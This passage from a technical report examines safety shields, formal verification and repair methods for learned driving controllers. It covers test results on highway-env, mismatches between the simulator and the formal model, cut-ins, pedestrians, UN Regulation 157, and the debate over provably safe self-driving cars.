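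Prebet and colleagues drew starting states at random and kept only those that met the braking condition, so a car that braked at once could always avoid a crash. To find enough of these states, they had to thin out the simulated traffic. If both cars travel at 25 m/s and b is 3 m/s², the condition requires a gap of more than 41.7 metres. With a cycle time T of one second, the shield lets the ego car hold its speed if the gap exceeds 66.7 metres and accelerate if it exceeds 115 metres.

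### The same network behind two kinds of leader

Prebet and colleagues ran the network alone and with each of two shields. The fallback shield, a version of VeriPhy, brakes whenever the network proposes a forbidden action. The ranking shield, which uses Justified Speculative Control, takes the allowed action that the network ranks highest. The table combines results from the group's paper with figures from a talk they gave. Each row covers 1,000 runs and gives the reward as the mean plus or minus the standard deviation.

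| Setting | Controller | Reward | Runs with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Network alone | 17.63 ± 0.21 | 0% |
| Default | Fallback shield | 16.72 ± 0.32 | 0% |
| Default | Ranking shield | 17.63 ± 0.21 | 0% |
| Braking | Network alone | 5.44 ± 1.27 | 99.6% |
| Braking | Fallback shield | 16.47 ± 0.05 | 0% |
| Braking | Ranking shield | 16.47 ± 0.05 | 0% |

This network showed no fault in the default setting, but it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs when the leader braked hard. Braking in time would have prevented all of these crashes, and both shields did prevent them.

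In the default setting, the fallback shield reduced the reward by about 5%, while the ranking shield did not measurably reduce it. The car's actions help explain the difference. The car held its speed in 6.3% of time steps with the ranking shield and never with the fallback shield. The fallback shield would have let the car hold its speed whenever the network proposed it and it was permitted, so the network apparently never proposed it in those conditions. In those 6.3% of steps, the network probably ranked accelerating first, and the ranking shield selected its second-ranked action where the fallback shield would have braked.

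According to the theorem, the shield's rule prevents collisions in the model, for trips of any length. The zeros in the table come from a simulator that differs from the model in several ways. Prebet and colleagues also wrote their test version of VeriPhy in Python, without the verified compilation of the original. By themselves, zero crashes in 1,000 independent runs are compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 0.3%.

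### What an unsafe region is

Random tests measure how often a network fails from typical starting states. Prebet and colleagues used VerSAILLE, the offline method of Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, to find where failure is possible. The first network has two layers of 256 neurons. The verifier searched all two-car states that satisfy the invariant, and after 3.6 hours it had listed 14,917 unsafe regions.

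A region is a block with flat faces in the space of the network's inputs, which for two cars are essentially their positions and speeds. In each listed region, the verifier found that the network chooses an action the controller monitor rejects, and it gives one example state. Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s, 90 metres apart, and b is 3 m/s². If the network accelerates, this state is in an unsafe region, because accelerating requires a gap of 115 metres.

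The number of regions does not measure how often a car in ordinary traffic would enter one or crash. In the example, the ego car crashes only if the leader soon brakes hard. The regions also differ in size, and the verifier may report one continuous unsafe area as thousands of regions because it divides the input space into pieces that it can analyse.

To see which violations lead to crashes, Prebet and colleagues started simulations from the example states. They found 538 crashes behind a leader that followed the intelligent driver model and 3,593 behind one that made an emergency stop. The ego car could have avoided all 538 by braking. The verifier had picked the starting states for being dangerous, so these figures are not crash rates either. But they show that a car driven by the network can crash even in the default setting, where 1,000 random runs had produced no crashes.

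### A second network, trained on emergencies

Prebet and colleagues then trained a network on harder traffic. They started 80% of the training runs in states that satisfied the invariant. In every control round, each of the other cars had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop and continuing it. With one round per second, a given car has an 80% chance of starting a stop within ten seconds. They also shrank the network to two layers of 16 neurons, because verification time grows exponentially with network size. To simplify the task, they set both b and B to 5 m/s².

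In 1,000 random runs behind a braking leader, this network earned a reward of 16.08 ± 0.07 and never crashed. Verification still failed.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 random runs, braking leader | 996 | 0 |
| Cars covered by the offline check | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Duration of the check | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Unsafe regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes from the example states, default leader | 538 | 4,852 |
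| Crashes from the example states, braking leader | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The second network has fewer unsafe regions, but its example states led to more crashes. Neither figure shows which network is safer, because the two checks covered different numbers of cars and assumed different brakes. The second check also relied on an assumption, discussed in the next section, about the additional cars.

The contrast within the last column matters more, because a thousand random runs missed every state from which the simulator later produced 8,713 crashes. A larger random test might have found some of them, but its result would still depend on how the tester draws the starting states. The verifier avoids this dependence by searching the whole invariant.

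### Where the simulator and the model disagree

Several of these failures come from the simulator. Prebet and colleagues call the differences between a formal model and a simulator the "model2sim gap", by analogy with the better-known gap between simulation and reality. A network trained in a simulator that breaks the model's assumptions may learn behaviour that the proof rules out.

The first mismatch concerned the commands. The supplied networks raise or lower a reference speed, so their "brake" command can leave the car accelerating. Likewise, if the car is travelling at 30 m/s and the reference speed is 20 m/s, the command "faster" raises the reference to 25 m/s, and the car slows down.

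Prebet and colleagues instead used a configuration that sets the acceleration directly, which can also be set up wrongly without the simulator reporting an error. It is meant to take a minimum and a maximum acceleration, but it also accepts a list of actions and then spreads the network's choices between the first two entries. A user who enters −5, 0 and 5 would get the actions −5, −2.5 and 0, so the car could never accelerate.

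A second mismatch is in how the other cars behave. Traffic researchers designed the intelligent driver model to study congestion. Lead cars that use it in highway-env seldom brake hard, so a network that learns from rewards gets almost no penalty for a mistake that matters only in an emergency stop. The first network also trained with brakes that always delivered 5 m/s², although the specification allows them to deliver less. Prebet and colleagues suspect that a third cause is the default simulator, which draws its starting states from a small subset of those the specification permits.

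One of the shields, Justified Speculative Control, checks actions only while the world behaves as the model assumes. In early experiments, the simulator deviated from the model so often that a full model monitor would have switched the shield off in most states. Prebet and colleagues reduced the monitor to checking only whether the current state lies in the invariant. Even that was too strict, because the simulator occasionally produced speeds below zero or above the limit of 40 m/s, which lie outside the invariant and would have stopped the shield from checking the network. They widened the speed bounds in the check to keep the shield active. In the added states, the shield still applies its rule, but the theorem's assumptions no longer hold.

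The last mismatch appeared when the second network's crashes were replayed with a car that braked from the start. The car still crashed in 181 cases with the default leader and 40 with the braking leader, which is impossible according to the theorem.

The cause was the simulator's use of Euler's method, which divides time into short steps and moves each car through a whole step at its speed at the start of that step. A braking car therefore travels slightly too far in every step. Suppose the ego car travels at 30 m/s and the leader at 20 m/s, both brake at 5 m/s², and the gap is 50.2 metres. In reality, the ego car needs 90 metres to stop and the leader needs 40, so the cars stop 20 centimetres apart. With ten steps per second, the simulated cars travel 91.5 and 41 metres and overlap by 30 centimetres. With a hundred steps per second, they travel 90.15 and 40.1 metres and stop 15 centimetres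 apart.

Prebet and colleagues call these events "Euler crashes". With smaller simulation steps, the braking car no longer crashed, but almost all of the crashes caused by the network remained. A shield that permits every action up to the exact limit will allow Euler crashes in any simulator with coarse steps, unless the designer adds a small margin.

They conclude that highway-env is not a reliable basis for training safe networks. They also concede that they always favored the model, and could instead have kept the original commands and built a different model around them. The written specification supported their choice, but many projects have no such document.

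### A distance rule on the same simulator

In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues used the networks supplied with the case study without retraining them. Their shield, which they call an enforcer, compares the gap with the RSS distance and replaces the network's command when a rule applies. They wrote the rules as an abstract state machine, a formal model that a computer can analyse and execute, so they could run the same model in the tests that they had checked beforehand.

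Researchers tested three sets of rules on a single lane. The strictest requires the car to slow down if the gap is below the RSS distance for the worst case, with the ego car at top speed and the leader stationary. The second uses the RSS distance for the actual speeds. The third adds a command to speed up when the gap is well above that distance, for example by 70%.

The case study supplies two kinds of network. Ordinary networks are rewarded for speed and penalized for collisions, while adversarial networks are rewarded for colliding. Bombarda and colleagues ran each combination 50 times, for up to 100 simulated seconds per run. The table shows the mean distance travelled and the share of decisions that the enforcer changed in single-lane runs with one decision per second.

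| Rules | Ordinary: crashes | Distance | Changed | Adversarial: crashes | Distance | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.97 km | – | 50 | 0.08 km | – |
| Worst-case distance | 0 | 0.08 km | 14.7% | 0 | 1.34 km | 63.0% |
| RSS distance | 0 | 0.89 km | 21.1% | 0 | 1.47 km | 51.0% |
| RSS distance and speeding up | 0 | 1.44 km | 40.3% | 0 | 1.47 km | 51.0% |

Across all settings, including two decisions per second and a three-lane motorway, Bombarda and colleagues counted 210 crashes in 400 runs without the enforcer and one crash in 800 runs with it. However, 200 of the 210 crashes came from the adversarial networks, which crashed in every run without the enforcer. The ordinary network never crashed on a single lane, with or without the enforcer, so those tests can show how the rules affected distance but cannot show an improvement in safety.

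Under the strictest rule, the ordinary network covered only 80 metres in 100 seconds. With the constants that Prebet and colleagues used for the same case study, even with b at 5 m/s², the worst-case distance is 245 metres. The car can detect a leader only within 200 metres, so it has to slow down for every leader it detects. Once the leader is out of range, the enforcer is inactive, but the ordinary network still slows to a stop. The adversarial network accelerates in the same situation, so it covered 1.34 kilometres under the same rule.

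The 51% figure for the adversarial network had a standard deviation of zero, so the enforcer changed 51 of 100 decisions in every run. At two decisions per second, it changed 101 of 200. The network always commands acceleration, so the car probably alternated between speeding up and slowing down. Such a ride would be safe but very uncomfortable, and the discomfort would not show up in the crash count or the distance.

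The single crash with the enforcer happened on three lanes with the adversarial network, at one decision per second. The ego car detects only the four nearest cars ahead. Cars in other lanes filled those four places, so the car in its own lane went undetected until the ego car overtook one of the others, too late to avoid a crash. Bombarda and colleagues report that two decisions per second solved the problem, since 100 runs at that rate produced no crash. But if the true crash rate were still one in 50, there would be a 13% chance of seeing none in 100 runs. The researchers acknowledge that rare failures may remain possible.

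Computing time was not a serious obstacle. Even in the slowest setting, the enforcer needed about 30 milliseconds per decision, including exchanging messages with a separate server. A car at 30 m/s travels less than a metre in that time.

Bombarda and colleagues used a model checker, a program that searches all the states of a model for violations of a property. It confirmed, for instance, that the enforcer always commands "slower" when the gap is at or below the RSS distance. This proves that the rules fire as intended, but not that the car avoids a collision, because the checked properties do not describe how the cars move. The supplied networks also use commands that adjust a reference speed, so "slower" does not always mean braking. The absence of crashes is therefore only an observation from the starting states that the simulator happened to produce. Bombarda and colleagues do not report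 excluding states in which a crash was already unavoidable.

### Joining a platoon with a time-to-collision check

Some shields use a simpler measure of danger called time to collision. It is the gap between two cars divided by their closing speed, which gives the number of seconds until they touch if neither changes speed. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (Yin, Kasmi and Farhi, 2026) uses it for automated cars that join a platoon, a line of automated cars driving close together. The platoons have their own lane, and the joining car enters from a lane shared with human drivers.

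Every half second, a network outputs either a lane change or one of five accelerations between −2 and 2 m/s². The shield allows the lane change only if the time to collision is at least 2 seconds with both the last car of the platoon ahead and the first car of the platoon behind. It allows a change of speed only if the time to collision with the neighbours in the current lane is at least 1 second. If the check fails, the car abandons the attempt to join.

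Yin and colleagues compared this shield with a training penalty for low times to collision. They tested three learning methods: deep Q-networks (DQN), its variant double DQN, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). With the penalty and no shield, PPO joined successfully in more than 97.5% of attempts and collided in less than 1%, at all traffic levels. DQN and double DQN succeeded in less than 90% of attempts when the platoon lane carried 2,000 vehicles per hour. At this level, Yin and colleagues replaced the penalty with the shield and varied the traffic in the other lane between 500 and 2,000 vehicles per hour. The table gives the range of results over four such tests.

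| Method with shield | Joined | Failed to join correctly | Collided | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 91.6–93.7% | 0.1–0.2% | 0.0% | 6.1–8.3% |
| Double DQN | 95.5–97.1% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.0% | 2.8–4.3% |
| PPO | 94.4–96.9% | 0.3–0.4% | 0.0–0.1% | 2.8–5.2% |

The shield turned most collisions, and a few joins that would have succeeded, into abandoned attempts. For PPO, it reduced collisions further than the penalty did but also lowered the success rate. The other two methods succeeded more often with the shield than with the penalty.

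The observed collision rates for DQN and double DQN were zero when rounded to a tenth of a percent. Yin and colleagues write of "guarantees" that both avoid collisions, but no theorem supports this. With PPO, 0.1% of attempts in the heaviest traffic still ended in a collision. The attempts started from states in the simulated traffic, with the last car of the chosen platoon between 150 metres behind the joining car and 5 metres ahead of it.

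Time to collision cannot support a guarantee of the kind proved for car-following. Suppose two cars travel at 25 m/s, 5 metres apart. The gap is not shrinking, so the time to collision is infinite and the check succeeds. If the leader then brakes at 5 m/s² and the follower brakes equally hard half a second later, the follower crashes because it needed a gap of 12.5 metres. Time to collision measures the danger at the present speeds, whereas the braking condition also covers what the leader may do next. Cars in a platoon can drive this close only because they exchange data and brake almost together.

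### Repairing a controller before it drives

ReachECO, a method by Kresse and colleagues, corrects a learned controller once, before deployment, whereas a shield corrects a bad decision each time the controller makes it. ReachECO works on controllers that divide the range of each input into a finite number of steps. These steps divide the state space into cells, and the controller has one fixed action for each cell.

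ReachECO starts with a reachability analysis. When one of the computed sets touches an unsafe state, the method looks for a different action in the preceding cell. If no action helps there, the car is already going too fast, so the method goes back another step and looks for an action that keeps the car safe for one step longer. It repeats this until it finds an early enough correction or reaches the starting states, where it may fail.

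Corrections for different failures can conflict because they may require different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver therefore searches for one set of actions that satisfies all the corrections and stays close to the original controller. The method then resumes the analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect. The repair is a small lookup circuit that adds a stored correction to the controller's output in the changed cells and zero everywhere else.

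Kresse and colleagues tested this on adaptive cruise control behind a leader with constant speed. They started from states in which the ego car was closing in, the gap was less than 100 metres and braking could still prevent a crash. Their analysis covered about 96% of these states. It left out the rest because it used only boxes of states entirely on the safe side of the boundary.

None of the five trained controllers passed verification at first. ReachECO repaired all five, and their mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. When the method was given the states from which a crash is unavoidable, the repair and the proof took 2 seconds and changed 8.2% of the cells. When it was given only the requirement that the gap not become negative, and could try only full braking as a correction, it took 19 seconds and changed 12.6%. Retraining the same kind of controller on its failures until it passed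 verification took 25 seconds and changed 96.9%. Another retraining method, which had no information about unavoidable crashes, ran for 200,000 further steps, and none of the resulting controllers was safe in all its test runs.

The analysis found an invariant within 200 steps in all five cases, so its proof that no crashes occur holds for unlimited time. The proof covers only the given starting states and a leader that never changes its speed, so it would not apply to the braking setting of the ABZ case study. It also depends on the formulas that bound the car's motion between two decisions. Kresse and colleagues derived these formulas with the help of generative AI tools and then reviewed them. An error in the formulas would invalidate the certificate.

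Their second driving task, Car2D, resembles the case of Prebet and colleagues' second network. The original controller had no unsafe runs in 1,000 tests, but the analysis found a possible violation after three time steps. ReachECO repaired it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, some of which the car had almost never entered in the test runs. Prebet and colleagues could confirm their network's faults with thousands of simulated crashes, but for Car2D it is unclear whether the 39 cells contained real but rare errors or the computed sets were too coarse to prove the original controller safe.

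## Other traffic and road users that the proof leaves out

Most of the tests above put the ego car behind a leader in a single lane, as the theorem does. On a real road, there are usually also a car behind it and others in the next lane, and sometimes a person at the roadside. The two-car theorem is still true there, but the shield may allow no action, or the car may be in a state the theorem does not cover.

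### A leader and a follower at once

Prebet and colleagues prove the leader and follower cases separately. Suppose the ego car has both a leader and a follower. All three cars travel at 20 m/s, can brake or accelerate at 5 m/s², and have a top speed of 40 m/s. The cycle time T is one second. The leader is 10 metres ahead and the follower 20 metres behind.

Each pair meets the starting condition of its own theorem. If the ego car and the leader both braked now, each would travel 40 metres and they would stop 10 metres apart. If the ego car and the follower both accelerated to top speed, they would stay 20 metres apart. But the shield also has to find an action for the next second. By the formulas derived earlier, an acceleration a is safe with respect to the leader if

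10 > (a/5 + 1)(a/2 + 20),

which holds only for a below about −2.3 m/s². It is safe with respect to the follower if

20 > (1 − a/5)(20 − a/2),

which holds only for a above zero. No acceleration satisfies both.

Either fallback can lead to the crash that the other would prevent. If the ego car brakes at 5 m/s² while the follower accelerates at 5 m/s², the follower hits it after two seconds, travelling 20 m/s faster. If the ego car accelerates while the leader brakes, it hits the leader after 1.4 seconds, travelling 14 m/s faster.

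If the leader brakes to a standstill and the follower never brakes, the space between them shrinks to zero whatever the ego car does. Longer gaps only delay this. No single-lane invariant can therefore protect the ego car from both neighbours if the follower is free to do anything.

The usual solution is to assume that the follower reacts, as the many-car proof of Loos and colleagues does. The shield then has to satisfy only the condition for the leader, and it can always brake. In exchange, the ego car's safety depends on a driver it cannot control. In the example, a follower that starts braking at 5 m/s² one second after the ego car stops just as the bumpers touch. If it reacts after 1.5 seconds, it hits the ego car at a closing speed of 7.5 m/s. This is a serious omission, because rear-end collisions are the most common type of accident and among the most severe, according to Wang, Sidorenko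 and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*

The assumption also makes needless braking seem harmless, since the proof ignores the risk of being hit from behind. A shield can reduce that risk without weakening the guarantee against hitting the leader. Clipping to just below −2.3 m/s² gives the follower more time than switching to full braking. The ego car can also keep a longer gap to its leader so that it never has to brake hard. At 20 m/s, with a leader that may brake at 5 m/s², a gap of 46.7 metres lets the ego car coast for a second and then stop at only 3 m/s². But the longer gap takes up road space and makes other cars more likely to move into it.

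### When full braking causes the crash

Wang and colleagues study the middle vehicle of three in an emergency. The front vehicle brakes as hard as it can and warns the others by radio. The rear vehicle also brakes fully once it receives the warning, so only the middle vehicle has a choice.

In their main comparison, the front and rear vehicles travel at 20 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s², while the middle one travels at 18 m/s and can brake at 7 m/s². The middle vehicle starts braking 0.5 seconds after the front one does, and the rear vehicle 0.8 seconds after the front one. Suppose the gaps are 10 metres in front of the middle vehicle and 8 metres behind it. If the middle vehicle brakes at 7 m/s², the rear one hits it after about 2.1 seconds, at a closing speed of 5.4 m/s. If it brakes at 4.9 m/s², all three stop without colliding, with about 1.3 metres left in front of the middle vehicle and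 0.7 metres behind it.

A shield that considers only the leader would allow the middle vehicle to brake fully or more gently, and one that switches to full braking would make the wrong choice. Wang and colleagues measured harm by the square of the closing speed, weighted by the vehicles' masses. Full braking by the middle vehicle caused the most harm on average. The harm rose with the total distance between the vehicles, because a longer gap behind the middle vehicle gave the difference in speed more time to grow before the impact. Networks trained to vary the braking over time did better than the best constant braking rate at every distance tested.

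They also add a shield that predicts the harm from the network's braking and from the best constant braking rate, then uses whichever has the lower predicted harm. This is a weaker guarantee than a proof of collision-freedom, since both options may end in a crash. The prediction also requires the speeds, braking limits and delays of both neighbouring vehicles. Vehicles that communicate by radio can share these figures, but an ordinary human-driven car does not transmit its braking limit or its driver's reaction time.

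### A car that cuts in

Suppose the ego car is travelling at 30 m/s with b = 5 m/s², and a car moves into its lane 15 metres ahead at 25 m/s. Leaders may brake at up to 8 m/s². The braking condition requires a gap of 50.9 metres, so the lane change puts the ego car outside the invariant even though its shield has worked correctly.

If the newcomer holds its speed and the ego car brakes at once, the two cars travel at the same speed after one second, with 12.5 metres between them. If the newcomer instead brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as it has entered, the gap after t seconds is

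15 − 5t − 1.5t²,

which reaches zero after about 1.9 seconds. The ego car is then still almost 11 m/s faster.

When the state is outside the invariant, therefore, at least one permitted behaviour of the newcomer leads to a crash if the ego car's brakes deliver no more than b, but the newcomer may not behave that way. If the ego car brakes immediately, it avoids a collision as long as the newcomer brakes at a constant rate below about 4.2 m/s². If the newcomer holds its speed, the braking condition is true again after 1.4 seconds, and the theorem applies again from then on.

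The shield should brake during those 1.4 seconds, and harder than b if the road allows it. To keep the guarantee throughout, the designer would have to prevent such cut-ins or prepare for them. The many-car proof prevents them by forbidding a car to enter a lane without enough space, but human drivers do not follow that rule. A separate lane with a barrier would stop cars from entering, but would cost money to build. A lower speed also helps, but for a 15-metre gap to be enough, the ego car would have to travel below 23.3 m/s, which is slower than the cars beside it.

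### What regulators require for cut-ins

*UN Regulation No. 157* sets a less demanding standard. It covers the approval of automated lane keeping systems, which Wagner describes as essentially level 3 automation, where the car drives itself but a person must take over on request. It has been in force since January 2021, and the UN treaty record lists 57 parties.

The system has to avoid a collision with a car cutting in under three conditions, set out in the copy on the legal research site Lexploria. The newcomer must hold its speed, which is lower than that of the automated car. Its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before a reference point at which it counts as having entered the lane. The time to collision at that point must also exceed a threshold, which the regulation gives as

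closing speed/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds.

The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² would just prevent the collision, and the second allows for a delay. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the threshold is 0.77 seconds, or a gap of 3.8 metres. The newcomer in the example enters 15 metres ahead, three seconds from a collision, so an approved system would have to avoid hitting it if it was visible for long enough.

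The regulation thus requires the car to handle a gap of 3.8 metres, whereas the theorem offers no guarantee below 50.9 metres. Most of the difference comes from what each assumes about the newcomer. The regulation's rule covers a common motorway manoeuvre but does not apply if the newcomer brakes. Where the regulation gives no specific criterion, the system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. An approval authority can judge a car by that standard, but using it in a theorem prover would require expressing it in numbers.

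The first version of the regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h, according to *UN R157*, a page on the vehicle-rules site GlobalAutoRegs. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes, so the example's 108 km/h would have been illegal before then. Braking at 5 m/s², a car needs 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 130 metres from 130 km/h.

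### Cars farther ahead

To check the second network with more than one other car on the road, Prebet and colleagues assumed that each car is slower than the one directly ahead of it. Their reason is that the ego car's leader can then avoid the car ahead of it by braking.

Without such an assumption, car 2 might hit car 3 and lose speed faster than any brakes could slow it. In the collision model of Wang and colleagues, a car that hits a stationary car of the same mass keeps at most half its speed, so a leader travelling at 25 m/s would instantly drop to 12.5 m/s or less. An ego car following at 30 m/s with a gap of 51 metres meets the braking condition for b = 5 and B = 8. But if the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego car at 5 m/s² from the moment of the leader's collision, the ego car still hits the leader at about 17 m/s.

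The assumption excludes the tail of a jam, where cars farther ahead are slower than those behind them and such a collision is most likely. The verifier did not search those states, so the second network's 11,059 unsafe regions do not include any faults that appear only there. Even if the verifier had found none, the network could still have been unsafe there. The order of speeds can also change within a second, as soon as car 3 brakes.

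Ordinary inattention can cause the same kind of sudden stop. Suppose a line of cars travels at 20 m/s with gaps of 20 metres, and every driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. The first car brakes at 4 m/s² and stops in 50 metres. Each following driver has a 20-metre gap but travels 30 metres before braking, so each car has 10 metres less to brake in than the car ahead. The second driver must brake at 5 m/s², the third at 6.7 and the fourth at 10, which is more than many tyres can manage. If the fourth car hits the third, the ego car behind it has a leader that decelerates faster than the assumed limit B.

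The ego car can prepare for this by keeping enough distance to stop before a stationary object. At 30 m/s, that takes 90 metres, or 120 if the car may coast for one second before braking. With the same second of coasting, it needs only 63.75 metres behind a leader that is travelling at the same speed and can brake at no more than 8 m/s². If all cars are 5 metres long, increasing the gap from 63.75 to 120 metres reduces a lane's capacity from about 1,570 to 860 cars per hour. Slowing to 20 m/s reduces the required gap to 60 metres and raises capacity to about 1,110 cars per hour, but the trip takes 50% longer.

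### Neighbouring lanes and oncoming traffic

When the ego car itself changes lanes, no gap to its new follower is long enough if that driver may ignore the ego car. A proof for lane changes must therefore assume that the follower starts braking within a stated time.

Two cars may also enter the same space from opposite sides. On a three-lane road, a car on the left and a car on the right can each find the middle lane empty and start to move into it. The many-car model lets cars enter a lane one at a time, so the second car always has data on the first, but on the road both may check at the same moment. A car can reduce this risk by watching the lane beyond the one it is entering and moving over slowly enough to turn back. It then has to monitor more traffic and give up some lane changes that would have been safe. The choice of which cars to track can also matter. The shielded car of Bombarda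 and colleagues crashed because vehicles in other lanes had filled its list of four.

The proof in *Slow Down, Move Over* covers oncoming cars only if both drivers brake. On an ordinary country road, cars pass each other perhaps two metres apart, and either could cross the centre line at the last moment. Nobody could drive on such a road under a guarantee that allowed for this, so a proof would have to assume that oncoming drivers stay in their lane.

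Driving more slowly makes a head-on collision less severe but does not rule it out, whereas a barrier between the two directions does. This is one reason to restrict where a system may operate. The first version of Regulation 157 allowed automated lane keeping only on roads that physically separate opposing traffic and ban pedestrians and cyclists. This removes two difficult problems, but a person must drive on every other road.

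### Pedestrians and reasonable behaviour

A pedestrian can change direction much faster than a car, and may not be in the road at all when the danger begins. Suppose someone stands y metres to the side of the car's path and starts towards it at speed p. The person reaches the path after y/p seconds. The car needs up to T seconds to react and then brakes at b. It can either stop short of the crossing point or get there first, whatever its distance when the person starts to move, if

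y/p ≥ T + v/(2b).

The table shows the highest speed that meets this condition with T = 0.5 seconds and b = 5 m/s². It does not cover the case in which the pedestrian walks into the side of the car.

| Distance from the car's path | Walking at 1.5 m/s | Running at 3 m/s | Sprinting at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 6 km/h | No safe speed | No safe speed |
| 3 m | 54 km/h | 18 km/h | 4 km/h |
| 5 m | 102 km/h | 42 km/h | 18 km/h |

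If a shield assumed that anyone might sprint into the road, the car would have to crawl or stop beside every occupied pavement, whereas if it assumed that everyone on the pavement will stay there, the car could pass at any speed. Both assumptions lead to valid theorems, and there is no mathematical reason to choose one over the other.

Engineers have tried to set a standard for which actions by other road users a car should allow for. IEEE 2846, published in 2022, sets out a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that designers must consider in their safety models, and methods for checking that a model does so. The assumptions are based on experience of what is reasonably foreseeable. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) contrasts this approach with requiring a car to allow for people jumping sideways into the road at a moment's notice.

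Designers still need values for the assumptions in each situation. A companion document from IEEE (2024) describes how to choose them, update them as the situation develops, and check them by analysing what the safety model then does. For example, p might need to be higher outside a school as pupils leave than on an empty street at night. IEEE reports that an amendment approved in 2025 extends the standard to more scenarios and road users.

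In a formal proof, p can remain a symbol, as b and B do in the car-following theorem. The standard then helps justify the value the designer chooses for p, and outsiders can challenge that value without redoing the proof. But some people will still exceed a foreseeable limit. If one pedestrian in a million runs faster than the assumed p, a fleet that passes ten million pedestrians a day will pass about ten who do. Most will not run into the road, but the theorem does not cover those who do.

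RSS also covers pedestrians. It gives them priority in residential streets. A car must drive so that it stays at least 50 centimetres away from them even if it accelerates during its reaction time before braking. It must also brake for people without priority if they enter the road at a safe distance. These rules assume limits on how pedestrians move, so a car that obeys the rules may still hit a person who suddenly runs out from close by.

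### Hidden road users and debris

A shield can only apply its test to objects it has detected. A common precaution is to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance the sensors can see. With T = 0.5 seconds and b = 5 m/s², a car that can see 50 metres ahead can drive at up to 72 km/h, and one that can see 20 metres at up to 43 km/h. This protects the car from a stationary obstacle just beyond a bend or the top of a hill, but an oncoming car would use up part of the visible distance.

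The car needs a stricter speed limit where people may be hidden beside the road. If a row of parked vans stands one metre from the car's path and a pedestrian may step out between any two of them, the car would have to drive at 6 km/h along the entire row, according to the table, even if nobody is there. If the pedestrian might be running, no speed is safe. A designer can assume a lower pedestrian speed, move the car farther from the vans or keep it out of such streets. Roadside sensors that can see behind the vans would also help, but someone has to install and maintain them, and the proof must account for their failures.

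Regulation 157 makes a similar distinction. The clauses quoted in WordDisk's *Collision avoidance features* require the car to stop behind a stationary vehicle, a stationary road user or a blocked lane at any speed up to the system's maximum. They also require it to avoid a crossing pedestrian, but only one who is "unobstructed", which excludes the person between the vans.

The leader can hide debris from the ego car. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, 64 metres apart, and the leader drives over a box that fits between its wheels. The leader does not brake, so it stays well within the assumed limits. The box then appears 64 metres ahead of the ego car, which needs 90 metres to stop at 5 m/s². Even if the ego car brakes immediately, it hits the box at 16 m/s. The theorem still holds because the gap to the leader never becomes negative.

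The same happens when a leader swerves around a broken-down car at the last moment. A gap of 120 metres would cover both cases if the sensors recognise the object as soon as it comes into view, but it would reduce road capacity by the amount calculated above. Steering around the object may take less distance than stopping, but it requires a model of the neighbouring lanes and the road users in them.

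A learned program usually recognises the objects around a self-driving car. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, warn that it is hard to build a guard for such a car that does not depend on machine learning to perceive other vehicles. A shield with this dependence checks a learned controller using data from another learned component, and a proof of the shield does not cover errors in that data. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several different kinds of perception and layers of protection, with simpler systems guarding the more complicated ones. This lowers the chance that an error goes unnoticed, but two cameras may both miss a dark object at night.

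### The dispute over provably safe driving

Some advocates of provable safety cite self-driving cars as an example of where engineers could soon achieve a guarantee. In their proposal, proofs rule out certain bugs in the operating system, and conventional reliability engineering supplies failure rates for sensors and brakes. RSS defines what counts as careful driving, and a shield keeps the network's outputs within those rules.

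Advocates claim that such a car would not *cause* an accident as long as its assumptions hold, apart from a small and known rate of equipment failures. They do not claim that it would never be in one. Preventing all harm would require a system that controlled everyone on the road, which few people would want.

Critics object that the model leaves out most causes of accidents. The road may be more slippery than the car has estimated. The sensors may work perfectly while the software misreads the layout of a junction. Roadworks may force the car onto ground where the lane rules make no sense, and pedestrians may not behave as the rules assume. Critics argue that the proof concerns a greatly simplified world, and that the hard part is showing that its conclusion holds in the real one. They also point out that advocates have sometimes claimed that the car will have no accidents, when the proof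 could support only the claim that it will cause none.

The advocates accept that correction and now state their assumptions more prominently. They reply that engineers already have methods for dealing with uncertain grip and faulty sensors, and that RSS does include pedestrians. They consider a proof useful if it settles one well-defined part of the problem, just as a proof that a program has no memory errors is useful even though someone may still trick its user into revealing a password.

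This reply is convincing as a defence of the theorem, but less so as a defence of the car. Component failure rates do not cover cases where a sensor works as designed but the software misunderstands the scene. It is also not always clear who caused an accident. If a car slides on spilled oil, the cause might be the lorry that spilled it, the authority that left it there or the car that drove too fast for the conditions. The definitions in RSS determine the answer, but courts and the public may reach a different one.

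Bloomfield and Rushby describe an example from San Francisco. A car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw them under the wheels of a self-driving car operated by Cruise. The self-driving car then dragged the pedestrian for several yards. It had not caused the first collision, so a rule about who caused the first impact would not have covered the dragging. Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, and Bloomfield and Rushby add that the company's poor initial response probably contributed to that decision.

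Critics also doubt that a shield can keep a learned controller safe and still let the car drive well. They expect a shield to be too restrictive if it allows only actions that are safe whatever other road users do, and the proof fails if it allows more. The evidence is mixed. The shields tested by Prebet and colleagues prevented every crash behind a single leader, with little loss of performance. But if the car behind is not required to brake, the shield may have no action it can allow. The car may also have to drive very slowly past parked vans. The objection is therefore much stronger for a city street than for a motorway lane.

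Even rare events can matter if the model leaves them out. Bloomfield and Rushby put the fatal accident rate of cars in the United States at a little over one per 100 million miles, and they report wide agreement that self-driving cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer. If an event outside the model kills someone once every 100 million miles, the car cannot come near that target, even with a perfect proof about everything else.

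### World models beyond the road

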